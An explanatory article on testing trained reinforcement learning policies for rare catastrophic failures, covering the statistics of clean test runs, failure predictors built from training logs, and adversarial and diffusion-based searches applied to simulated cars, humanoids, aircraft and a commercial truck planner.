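# Finding rare catastrophic states in trained reinforcement learning policies

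## What is a rare catastrophic state, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Researchers have used it to train game players, walking robots and self-driving cars. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action. A policy can do well in almost every run and still fail disastrously in a few situations that its developers never saw. Developers ordinarily test a policy by running it many times and counting failures, but these runs rarely reach those situations, so they are hard to find before anyone relies on the policy.

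### States, rewards and Q-values

Suppose an agent drives a simulated car on a winding track. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested agents on a similar task, but the numbers here are simpler. Many times a second, the agent reads the car's position, its speed and the shape of the road ahead, which together make up the state. The agent then picks an action, such as braking or steering left, and the simulator moves the car to a new state. The agent gets a reward of 1 point for each step of progress and loses 1,000 points if the car hits the wall, which also ends the run. Each run is called an episode and begins from a starting condition, here a track shape that the simulator draws at random.

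The standard formal version is the Markov decision process, written as ⟨S, A, P, R, γ⟩ in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. P gives the probability that taking an action in a given state leads to a particular next state, and R gives the reward for taking that action there. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

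The last symbol, γ, is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ at 0.99, an endless stream of 1 point per step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and the 1,000-point penalty for a crash 500 steps ahead counts as only about 6.6 points.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the total (discounted) future reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy afterwards. On a straight road, holding speed might have a Q-value of 100 and braking one of 95, since braking loses a little progress. If holding speed at a sharp bend puts the car into the wall one time in five, and a crash is worth −1,000, its Q-value there is roughly 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120, while braking is still worth about 95. An agent that knew these values would brake, but agents only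 have estimates learned from experience, which can be badly off for a bend unlike those in training. If the network estimates 98 for holding speed and 95 for braking, the agent will hold its speed.

Unlike a system that labels photographs, a policy also partly determines which states it will meet. A car that takes one corner wide enters the next from an odd angle. Marzari and colleagues point out that errors can build up this way over a long run until the policy violates a safety requirement, even though each step looked sound alone.

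### Catastrophic failures and the states that lead to them

A catastrophic failure is an outcome so harmful that it outweighs the benefit of a great many good episodes. The auditor decides in advance which outcomes count. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a car company that judges one at-fault accident to outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. If its car has such accidents more often than once per 100 million miles, the company would do better not to deploy it. For testing, the auditor needs a yes-or-no event that a simulator can check, such as any collision with a wall on the track.

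A rare catastrophic state is one that the agent seldom reaches in normal operation and from which its policy is likely to fail catastrophically. Such states often form groups of similar states, so if the car can't handle one tight bend, it probably can't handle slightly tighter or wetter ones either. A failure region is a set of similar states or starting conditions in which failure is likely.

The definition combines how often the agent reaches a state with how likely it is to fail from there, and "catastrophic" adds how bad the failure is. People easily run these together. Suppose the car's record, if anyone could know it in full, looked like this:

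| Situation | Runs that reach it | Chance of a collision from there | Collisions per million runs | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bend | all | 1 in 200,000 | 5 | severe |
| Tight bend after a long straight | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 5 | severe |
| Narrow gate | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 | 5,000 | scratched paint |

Most collisions happen at the gate, but they hardly matter. The two bends cause equal harm, and random runs would take equally long to expose a crash at either. Only the tight bend is a rare catastrophic state, though. This distinction helps greatly in testing because an auditor who suspects the tight bend can start the car there and will see a crash after two runs on average. At the ordinary bend, a crash depends on chance events that the auditor does not control, so finding one still takes 200,000 runs on average even if every run starts there.

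Let f(x) be the probability of failure from starting condition x. The overall failure rate p is the average of f(x) over all starting conditions, each weighted by how often it occurs. The overall rate can therefore be small even if f(x) is close to 1 for some x, as long as that x is rare enough. It also doesn't measure how severe failures are, so an auditor has to track severity separately.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, did track it separately, in simulations of a commercial self-driving truck whose sensors misjudge the position of a nearby vehicle. They scored severity as the squared speed difference between the two vehicles at impact. For comparison they ran the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple textbook formula for driving in traffic. It crashed in 40.1% of random runs, with an average severity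 of 0.719. The commercial planner, the software that chooses the truck's path, did not crash once in 2,000 random runs. Two methods that deliberately search for harmful sensor noise did make it crash, and those collisions had average severities of about 115 and 165. So the planner with the spotless random record had much worse crashes in it than the planner that bumped into things all day. (This planner works by rules and optimisation, and nobody trained it by reinforcement learning, but the statistics of testing are the same for both.)

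### Three different jobs for an auditor

An auditor's simplest task is to find one failure. Engineers call this falsification, because a single crash disproves the claim that the system never crashes. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) also describes a more demanding task, finding the most likely failure under a model of the disturbances that occur in the real environment. This keeps the tester from settling for a crash that requires a very unlikely sequence of sensor errors.

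Estimating the failure rate p is a separate task from finding a failure, and it matters most for acceptance and certification. Finding a crash helps very little with this estimate. One of the searches that Warner and colleagues ran ended in a collision in 94.6% of its runs, but that search had learned to produce harmful noise, and the truck's failure rate in ordinary noise is far lower. A good estimate also requires samples from every kind of failure, as Uesato and colleagues note, whereas a search may stop after finding one.

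The remaining task is to describe the failure regions, which are all the starting conditions, or all the states, from which failure is likely. Marzari and colleagues treat listing unsafe regions as a separate verification problem. A developer needs this description to repair the policy, because knowing only that p is one in a million is not enough. For example, if the developer knows that the car fails when it takes bends tighter than a certain radius at more than a certain speed, they can retrain it on such bends or keep it off those roads.

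### The arithmetic of clean runs

Random testing, or vanilla Monte Carlo, runs the policy on conditions drawn from the expected operating distribution and counts the failures. If there are none, how much does that prove?

Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound U on the failure rate, set this chance to 5% and solve:

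(1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05, so U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small U, ln(1 − U) ≈ −U, and ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996, so U ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the truck's 2,000 clean runs, U ≈ 0.0015, or about one collision in every 670 runs. A truck with that collision rate would still have a 5% chance of completing 2,000 runs without a collision.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate. The truck's true rate may be one in 670 or anything lower, such as one in ten million. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make such side effects look more common than they are.

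Solving the formula for n shows that an auditor needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − η) clean runs to establish with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below η. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that a rate below one in 1,000 requires 2,995 runs for software that reads documents such as invoices. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) proves a theorem with the same sample size for safety-critical control systems. The count depends only on the tolerated risk and the desired confidence, so it is the same for a thermostat as for a huge neural network, and designing the policy better does not reduce it.

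For the same target of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence, Corso and colleagues' formula requires a much larger number of runs, about 1.8 million. It bounds the failure rate after a test with no failures using Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose result about averages. Both results are valid, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how little rare yes-or-no events vary from run to run, so the exact calculation is the one to use for such a test.

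Now take an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes, which was the median failure rate of the simulated humanoids that Uesato and colleagues trained to stay standing. It is tempting to think that 110,000 episodes would expose the failure. The formula gives these chances of seeing nothing:

| Random episodes | Chance of a clean record |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 110,000 | 37% |
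| 220,000 | 13.5% |
| 275,000 | 8% |
| 330,000 | 5% |

A 95% chance of seeing even one failure takes about 330,000 episodes. Training took roughly 275,000, so a test as long as the whole of training would still miss the problem one time in twelve, and few developers spend as much on testing as on training. (Uesato and colleagues write in an appendix that twice the expected waiting time leaves a better-than-even chance of seeing no failure. Their own formula gives 13.5%, as in the table.)

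Measuring the failure rate takes many more episodes than seeing one failure. The relative error of a count of k rare events is about 1/√k, so a standard error of 10% requires 100 failures, or 11 million episodes for this agent. In the humanoid experiments, even an estimate within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time took 510,000 random episodes.

Running that many tests is hard in a simulator and close to impractical on the road. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it causes no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported at the time. RAND concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply enough evidence of safety for deaths and injuries. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in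 Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, used New York's taxis for comparison. The taxis had one critical crash per 134 million miles in 2015, and showing that a driverless fleet matches that record would take around 400 million test miles with no such crash. They call test lengths of this kind optimistic.

### Why average reward hardly moves

Developers of reinforcement learning agents mostly judge them by average reward per episode, which is even less sensitive to rare failures than a failure count. Suppose a clean episode on the track lasts 1,000 steps and earns 1,000 points, while a crash halfway through brings a 1,000-point penalty, for a total of 500 − 1,000 = −500. At one crash in 110,000 episodes, the crashes lower the true average by 0.014 points. Scores also vary among ordinary episodes, since some tracks are slower. If those scores have a standard deviation of 50, the average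 over 10,000 episodes is uncertain by about 0.5 points, more than thirty times the effect of the crashes.

A larger penalty for crashes does not make the test more likely to detect them. Suppose the auditor sets the penalty for one crash equal to the reward from a million good episodes. The expected loss from crashes is then about 9,000 points per episode, nine times what a clean episode earns, so the policy does far more harm than good. But a test of 10,000 episodes still has a 91% chance of containing no crash, and in that case the average is 1,000 points regardless of the penalty.

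Very large penalties for failure weaken the standard guarantees for averages. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the number of runs needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with the square of the range between the best and worst possible scores. Uesato and colleagues apply this to their example of a car company. If the penalty for a crash equals the reward for 100 million good miles, the guarantee requires 10¹⁶ times as many trips as it would if the penalty were no larger than the reward for ordinary driving.

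Training has the same weakness, because the agent also learns from random episodes and very rarely encounters its worst failures. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of a humanoid agent from evenly spaced points in training and ran each one 160,000 times. Although average reward usually rises fairly steadily during training, reliability did not, and the final version was not a dependable choice. In a separate comparison, a practical amount of random testing could not identify the most reliable version, because 36 of the 50 had no failures.

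### Conditions that the test did not sample

This arithmetic assumes, as Koopman and Wagner state, that testing is representative of real use and that faults arise at random and independently. The rule of three bounds the failure rate under the conditions the tester sampled. If real use differs from testing, the failure rate can exceed the bound even though the policy hasn't changed. In the earlier table, one run in 100,000 reaches the tight bend, where the car crashes half the time, so the bend causes a crash in one run in 200,000. In a mountain region where one run in 50 reaches such a bend, it would cause a crash in one run in 100.

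The truck's 2,000 clean runs are similarly narrow. The simulated error affected only the perceived position of the nearest vehicle, and it followed a bell curve that widened with distance. The runs provide no evidence about errors in perceived speed or heading, or about stretches of road where the sensors are less accurate than in the simulation.

Real mileage has the same limits. By the end of June 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company still lacks the miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Its figures show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. But Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*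 notes that the comparison leaves out motorways and comes from cities where it practically never snows. It therefore supports a conclusion about dry city streets but provides very little evidence about icy motorways. The rule of three also strictly applies only to one fixed policy, so the mileage count has to restart with each new version.

Some testers therefore measure how much of the range of possible conditions they have covered, regardless of how probable each condition is. One such measure in the survey by Corso and colleagues is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball containing no tested point in the space of possible disturbances. A larger radius means a larger untested gap. Dispersion is hard to compute when a disturbance has many dimensions, and tests can still miss a failure region smaller than the remaining gaps. Only formal verification leaves no gaps, because it proves a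 property for every case in a mathematical model, but it scales poorly to large networks and long runs. For most trained policies, the auditor has a limited number of runs and must choose which conditions to test.

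## How can an agent's training history point to its remaining failures?

An auditor with a limited number of runs would like to start them in the conditions where the policy is most likely to fail. The agent's training log gives some idea of which conditions those are. Training may take hundreds of thousands of episodes, and the agent fails often in the early ones. If the developer records the starting condition and outcome of each episode, the log contains many examples of conditions that were once hard for the agent. Uesato and colleagues used such a log to train a failure predictor, a model that takes little compute to run and estimates the probability of failure f(x) from a starting condition x.

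### Learning from weaker versions

If the auditor knew f(x) exactly, they could find a failure fastest by running the agent from the x with the highest f(x) until it failed. But a reliable agent fails too rarely for the auditor to estimate f(x) by running the finished agent many times and training a classifier on the outcomes. The humanoid, for example, fails once in 110,000 episodes.

Earlier versions of the same agent fail far more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on episodes already logged from those versions. For each episode, the predictor receives the starting condition and a number showing how far training had progressed. If the training method adds random noise to the agent's actions to make it explore, the predictor also receives the amount of noise. The researchers left out the beginning of training, when the agent fails very often, and kept the last 150,000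 episodes for a driving agent and the last 200,000 for the humanoid.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the probability of failure splits into two factors:

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ).

Here θ identifies the version of the agent, g(x) is the difficulty of the starting condition, and h(θ) is how prone that version is to fail. Suppose an early version fails once in 100 episodes and the final one once in 100,000. Collecting 200 failures takes about 20,000 episodes with the early version and 20 million with the final one. Since g is the same for both, the predictor can learn g from the early version with about a thousandth as many episodes.

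The predictor will still have been trained on almost no failures of the final version, so its estimate of h for that version may be badly off. This doesn't matter for a search, which only needs the ranking to be right. Suppose the true failure probabilities are 0.005 at a tight bend and 0.00001 at a gentle one. If the predictor overestimates h tenfold at both, it gives 0.05 and 0.0001. The auditor still tests the tight bend first, because its estimated risk is 500 times higher.

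### From 110,000 episodes to 33

The search itself is short:

1. Draw n starting conditions at random from the expected operating distribution.
2. Score each one with the predictor, which costs almost nothing compared with simulating an episode.
3. Run the agent once from the starting condition with the highest score.
4. If the agent does not fail, draw a new batch and repeat.

Drawing fresh batches of candidates protects the auditor against errors in the predictor. If the predictor mistakenly gave one candidate the highest score, running the agent on that candidate repeatedly would never produce a failure. Every candidate also comes from the operating distribution, so any failure the auditor finds could happen in normal use.

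Uesato and colleagues used batches of 1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid, and tested five agents on each task. They compared the search with random testing and with replaying old failures, which means running the finished agent from every starting condition that led to a failure in training, most recent first. The table gives the median expected number of episodes to a first failure across the five agents, with the range in brackets.

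| Task | Random testing | Replay of old failures | Failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | no old failure recurred | 5 (3–11) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, this cut the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The humanoid's median fell to 11 episodes with batches of 100,000 and rose to 173 with batches of 1,000, so the ranking was useful even at its very top, where a flawed predictor is most likely to mislead.

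Replay is very easy to set up, and for most of the humanoids it was much faster than random testing. But one humanoid had learned to handle every starting condition it had failed on in training, while still failing on others, so replay found nothing and the testers had to go back to random runs. The driving agent had trained on tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, so fewer than 20 of the cases it had failed in training could occur in the test, and it passed them all. Testers using the predictor, which had learned from the same training history, still found a crash within about five episodes.

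### Searching outwards from old failures

Picking the starting condition with the highest predicted risk from a random batch works poorly if the riskiest conditions rarely appear in such batches. *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presented INDAGO, a tool that instead alters a starting condition step by step to raise its predicted risk.

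One task is parking a car. The starting condition is 24 numbers that give the car's position and heading, the target space, and which other spaces are occupied. INDAGO can search by hill climbing from a failure in the training log. It calculates which of the 24 numbers affects the predicted risk most, changes that number in the direction that raises the risk, and repeats. For example, the agent may once have failed with another car parked beside its target space and have since learned to handle that situation. Turning the agent's car to face the other way might make it fail again. INDAGO can also use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. With either method, INDAGO runs only the final candidate in the simulator.

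Biagiola and Tonella gave each method 100 starting conditions per task and counted the failures, averaged over ten repetitions:

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best of a random batch | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| INDAGO, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| INDAGO, genetic algorithm | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replay of training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

INDAGO did this with an inaccurate classifier. In the parking task, only 24% of the cases it flagged were recorded failures, and it missed 83% of the failures. Such a classifier can still guide a search, because it only has to indicate which changes to a case make failure more likely. To check that the failed tasks were possible, Biagiola and Tonella trained the agents further on them, and the agents learned to handle them all.

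The genetic algorithm found more failures than hill climbing, but most of its 42 crashes in driving were similar. Hill climbing found only 11 crashes there, spread more evenly across different kinds, which may be more useful to an auditor who wants to describe the failure regions. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) therefore adds a second goal to the search. Its method, INDAGO-Nexus, rewards candidates both for their predicted risk and for differing from those already chosen. In parking, it found fewer failures than INDAGO (a median of 10 against 14.5) but more distinct kinds (7 against 5). In driving, it found 5.5 kinds against 3. On the humanoid, both methods found only one kind.

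### Imagining the whole episode

INDAGO's classifier learns only from how each episode began and whether it failed. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the observations, actions and rewards logged at each step during training. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. Given a new starting condition, the model predicts the agent's first action, the result, the agent's next action, and so on until the episode ends. It does this without running the simulator or the real policy, because it has learned to imitate the agent from the log.

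At each imagined step t, the network estimates the probability dₜ that the episode ends there and the probability yₜ that such an ending would be a failure. The score of one imagined episode is

s = Σₜ Sₜ₋₁ · dₜ · yₜ,

where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the episode has lasted until step t. Suppose an imagined car reaches a tight bend, where the episode has a 30% chance of ending, and 90% of such endings would be crashes. Otherwise the car reaches the finish, with a 2% chance that the network calls the ending a failure. The score is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.284. DreamTest imagines several episodes from each starting condition and averages their scores.

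Xu and colleagues tested it on parking, a humanoid and the DonkeyCar driving simulator. They scored each predictor by the area under its precision–recall curve, which measures how well it ranks failures above successes. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the failure rate. They then used each method to choose 50 starting conditions and counted the failures that were not already in the training log.

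| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking quality: random order | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.128 |
| Ranking quality: best earlier predictor | 0.061 | 0.177 | 0.304 |
| Ranking quality: DreamTest | 0.120 | 0.198 | 0.422 |
| New failures in 50 runs: best earlier predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| New failures in 50 runs: DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |

The ranking improved by 97%, 12% and 39%, and the number of new failures found rose by 29%, 22% and 79%. Neither gain on the humanoid was statistically significant, perhaps because the imagined episodes add little there. When Xu and colleagues removed those episodes but kept the rest of the trained network, ranking quality fell by more than half in driving but hardly changed on the humanoid. A humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it will fall, while whether a car fails depends on how it drives the whole track.

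The imagined episodes are fairly rough. On DonkeyCar, an imagined car sometimes keeps driving past the point where the real one crashes, which pushes the scores towards zero. The scores can still keep their order, for the same reason as in the simplified case above.

These failures are fairly common, however. When Xu and colleagues re-ran starting conditions from the logs, the finished agents failed on 1.4% to 12.8% of them. In Biagiola and Tonella's experiments, random testing found about one failure in 100 runs. Both sets of experiments show that better predictors help with failures this common, but we don't yet know how much of the gain would carry over to an agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes.

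### How many old failures still fail?

All these methods rely on weak and strong versions of an agent failing in related ways. Uesato and colleagues say that their approach is insufficient if the final agent's failures look nothing like the earlier ones. Suppose early versions of a car crash on left bends because they have not learned to steer left, while the final version crashes only when a tight bend follows a long straight. A predictor that learned mostly from the early crashes would lead the auditor to test left bends. The predictor's training-progress input could correct this, but only if the log contains enough late failures.

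Xu and colleagues tested the assumption directly by running the final agent from starting conditions in the log and comparing the outcomes with those recorded. The number of recorded failures below is calculated from their reported failure rates.

| | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting conditions re-run | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Recorded failures among them | about 120 | about 750 | about 590 |
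| Recorded failures that now pass | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Recorded successes that now fail | 20 | 406 | 291 |

Only 2% to 10% of all labels changed, but most labels are successes, so even a small overall change can affect a large share of the failures. About 60% of the cases recorded as failures now succeed in parking and on the humanoid, and nearly 40% do on DonkeyCar. Many cases logged as successes now fail, and on the humanoid these make up more than half of the current failures.

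Some of these changes are probably due to chance. Agents often act with added noise in training, and the humanoid and driving simulators can give different results from the same start. On the humanoid, nearly equal numbers of labels changed in each direction, as expected if chance played a large part. In parking, far more failures turned into successes than the reverse, which looks more like learning. Re-running each case only once can't separate chance from learning.

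Even so, predictors trained on these outdated labels rank the final agent's failures far better than chance. DreamTest's ranking quality on the humanoid was 0.210 measured against the old labels and 0.198 against the new ones. A single old failure is weak evidence that the final agent will fail in the same place, but the pattern across thousands of episodes still shows which kinds of starting condition are risky.

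Biagiola and Tonella found something similar when they trained agents on easier versions of their tasks, so that old failures would be of little use. Replaying the old failures exposed only 1, 1 and 2 failures per 100 starting conditions in parking, humanoid and driving, while INDAGO, starting from random conditions, found 3, 12 and 10. For this test, they trained INDAGO's predictor on how close each episode came to failure, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. Using an ordinary pass-or-fail classifier instead exposed about 3 failures on each task. Near misses are thus a useful substitute when the log contains few failures.

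A search that starts from old failures in the log may also just find them again. In one DonkeyCar experiment by Xu and colleagues, a genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33 were exact copies of failures in the log. Biagiola and Tonella did not exclude such copies, so INDAGO's 42 driving failures may include some. When Xu and colleagues counted only new failures and used INDAGO's type of classifier, the genetic algorithm found 5.5 in driving, compared with 6.4 for picking the top of a random batch. In parking, the genetic algorithm still did clearly better, with 11.2 compared with 2.7.

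A failure from the training log that still occurs is a real fault, and replay found more failures than INDAGO in the parking task. Replaying the log takes little compute, so it makes sense to do that first and then search for new failures.

### Using knowledge of the task instead

An outside auditor may not have the training log. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) describes Prior Random Testing, a method that doesn't need one. The tester first specifies which starting values make the task hardest. In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, these are starts with the cart far from the centre and the pole already tilting. The method then spreads its tests as widely as possible, giving priority to the hard values.

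It builds each new test one dimension at a time, by looking for the value farthest from those it has already tried. Suppose a dimension runs from 0 to 1 and has been tested at 0.3 and 0.8. The midpoint between them is 0.25 from the nearest test, while 0 is 0.3 away, so the next value lies at or near 0. This rule tends to pick values near the edges of the range, which are often the hardest. If the hardest values lie in the middle, the tester applies a formula that swaps the middle and the edges.

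Lin and colleagues measured the average number of tests to a first failure, using agents that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random runs:

| Task | Random testing | Prior Random Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 492 | 63 |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 533 | 70 |
| Mountain Car (building up speed to climb a hill) | 2,177 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 1,261 | 525 |

In Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues assumed that the hardest start was at rest near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, but the agent's failures lay a short distance away, near −0.3. Their method still beat random testing, but MDPFuzz, a tool that uses the agent's rewards to guide its search, needed only 96 tests. In Cart Pole, MDPFuzz needed 2,341 tests because every successful run earns the same reward, so the rewards don't indicate where failures lie.

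The gain was smallest on the humanoid, probably because its starting condition has 47 dimensions. Setting every value to one extreme or the other gives 2⁴⁷ combinations, or about 140 trillion, so knowing that the extremes are hard barely narrows the search. A predictor trained on a log can learn which combinations matter. Lin and colleagues did not compare their method with INDAGO or DreamTest, though, so there is no direct measure of how much a log helps.

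Knowledge of the task has the advantage of carrying over from one agent to another. Lin and colleagues trained agents with several algorithms in Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and Mountain Car, and found clusters of failures in the regions they had expected to be hard. They also found isolated failures elsewhere. The method can find these only because it spreads its tests over the whole range.

All of these methods only choose where an episode starts, so they do little to speed up the search for failures that depend on chance events during the episode, like the crash at the ordinary bend. To find those failures sooner, a tester has to intervene while the episode is running.

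## How do adversarial searches bring failures to light?

In an adversarial search, a second program chooses the chance events in an episode, such as sensor errors, gusts of wind and the behaviour of other drivers. It learns over many simulated runs which choices make the policy fail.

An adversarial search with enough control over the environment can make almost any policy fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, causing a crash that no driver could avoid. The search therefore has to look for failures that are likely to occur.

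### Rewarding an adversary for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem of its own. The learner is the tester's agent, the adversary, and its actions are disturbances. The policy under test no longer learns and is simply part of the adversary's environment. Each step of a run goes as follows:

1. The adversary observes the state s of the simulator and chooses a disturbance x, such as an error in the perceived distance to the next car.
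2. The policy receives the disturbed observation and acts as usual.
3. The simulator moves to the next state. It returns the probability of x under the tester's model of disturbances and a signal that shows whether the policy has failed.
4. The adversary receives a reward and adjusts its later choices.

Lee and colleagues use this reward:

- R_E, a constant of zero or more, if the run ends in failure
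- −d if the run ends without failure
- log p(x | s) at every other step

Here d is the miss distance, for example the smallest gap between the car and the wall. The adversary uses d to judge which of two harmless runs came closer to a crash. Without it, all harmless runs would score the same, and the adversary could find its first failure only by luck.

The logarithms steer the adversary toward likely failures. Adding the logarithms of probabilities amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so the total reward ranks failures by the probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. Suppose the sensor errors follow a bell curve and are independent from step to step. An error of z standard deviations then lowers the adversary's reward by z²/2 points compared with no error. If the adversary causes a crash with ten errors of one standard deviation, it loses 5 points. If it causes a crash with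 one error of four standard deviations and no error in the other nine steps, it loses 8. The first sequence is e³, or about 20, times as probable, so the adversary learns to produce that one.

The tester must make the gap between R_E and −d large enough, or the adversary will maximize its reward by choosing ordinary noise and not pushing the policy toward failure. Once the adversary finds a failure, it optimizes only the probability of that failure, not its severity.

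Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. They received the software as a compiled program and could not see its internal state. Their adversary therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. The same seeds always produce the same run, so they could replay any failure exactly. They also describe a differential version, which runs two systems side by side and looks for likely disturbances that make one fail but not the other. Developers can use it to check whether retraining a policy has introduced new faults.

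The choice of learning algorithm affects the result. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which extended the method from aircraft to cars, found that deep reinforcement learning uncovered failures that were more probable than those found by tree search, and needed less computation.

### Retraining a generator on the least safe runs

Stress testing looks for the single most likely failure. An auditor who wants to describe the failure regions needs the other failures too, ideally in proportion to how often they would occur. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, try to draw samples from exactly that distribution,

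p*(x | failure) ∝ 1[x causes failure] · p(x),

where x is now the whole sequence of disturbances in a run and the bracket equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't.

The search uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to generate sequences of disturbances. During training, the network receives example sequences mixed with increasing amounts of random noise and learns to remove the noise in small steps. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new sequence. The network also receives a number for the safety margin that the sequence should produce, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles.

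The search alternates between simulation and training:

1. Draw disturbance sequences from the ordinary disturbance model, simulate them, record the safety margins and train the generator on the results.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, usually the least safe 30% to 50%, falls below it.
3. Ask the generator for sequences with margins between the threshold and outright failure, and simulate them to see what margins they really produce.
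4. Lower the threshold to match the least safe share of the new runs, and retrain the generator on the least safe of all runs so far.
5. Repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

If each round only kept the least safe 30% of samples, twelve rounds would reach events with a probability of 0.3¹², or about one in two million. The search can take fewer rounds if the generator is conditioned on smaller safety margins than most of those it was trained on. On a simple two-dimensional problem, Delecki and colleagues found that this conditioning reduced the number of rounds needed from eight to four.

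The generator first learns from ordinary noise, and each later version learns mostly from the output of earlier versions. This keeps the generator close to ordinary noise, although the loop never directly scores the probability of a disturbance.

Delecki and colleagues compared the method with stress testing on several controllers, including one that lands a simulated spacecraft and one that stops an F-16 from flying into the ground. Both methods could add errors to the controller's observations for 200 steps. As a reference set, they first collected 1,000 failures of each controller by random testing. For the lander, this took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on a single processor core. Coverage in the table is the share of these known failures that have a generated failure close by.

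| | Lunar lander | F-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in random testing | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 9,000 |
| Stress testing: runs that fail | 91% | 41% |
| Stress testing: coverage | 3% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion sampling: runs that fail | 67% | 69% |
| Diffusion sampling: coverage | 88% | 98% |

Stress testing made the lander miss its pad nine times out of ten, but almost always in the same way, which testers call mode collapse. The F-16 figure of 41% is an average over five repeats with a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so some adversaries must have caused a crash in nearly every run and others in hardly any. An adversary that finds no failures may have learned badly.

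### Both searches on a commercial truck

These controllers are simple and follow hand-written rules, so Warner and colleagues also tested whether the two searches would still work on a commercial planner. In their truck simulation, another vehicle merges in front, and the search chooses the errors in that vehicle's perceived position. At a distance of 50 metres, errors along the road have a standard deviation of 2 metres under the noise model. They trained each search on 1,000 runs, which took about 9 hours for stress testing and 13 for diffusion sampling, and then tested it on 300 more.

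| | Random testing | Stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-probability of the errors | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Stress testing looks far better if the only aim is to see a crash, but its errors were much less probable than those from diffusion sampling, which were about as probable as ordinary noise. The gap of nearly 1,400 is enormous on a logarithmic scale, though part of it could come from the length of the runs, since each additional step before a collision usually lowers the total. Even the 3.1% is a large improvement on random testing.

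The adversary's settings had a large effect on how often the truck crashed. In preliminary trials of 300 runs each, Warner and colleagues tried four learning rates, which control how much the adversary changes after each batch of experience. Two led to collisions in 96% of runs and the other two in only 3%. When the penalty for a run without a collision was 1,000 points, 72% of runs ended in a collision, with an average log-probability of −2,124. Raising the penalty to 10,000 points increased the share to 96% but lowered the average log-probability to −5,360. A collision rate from stress testing therefore depends on the adversary at least as much as on the truck.

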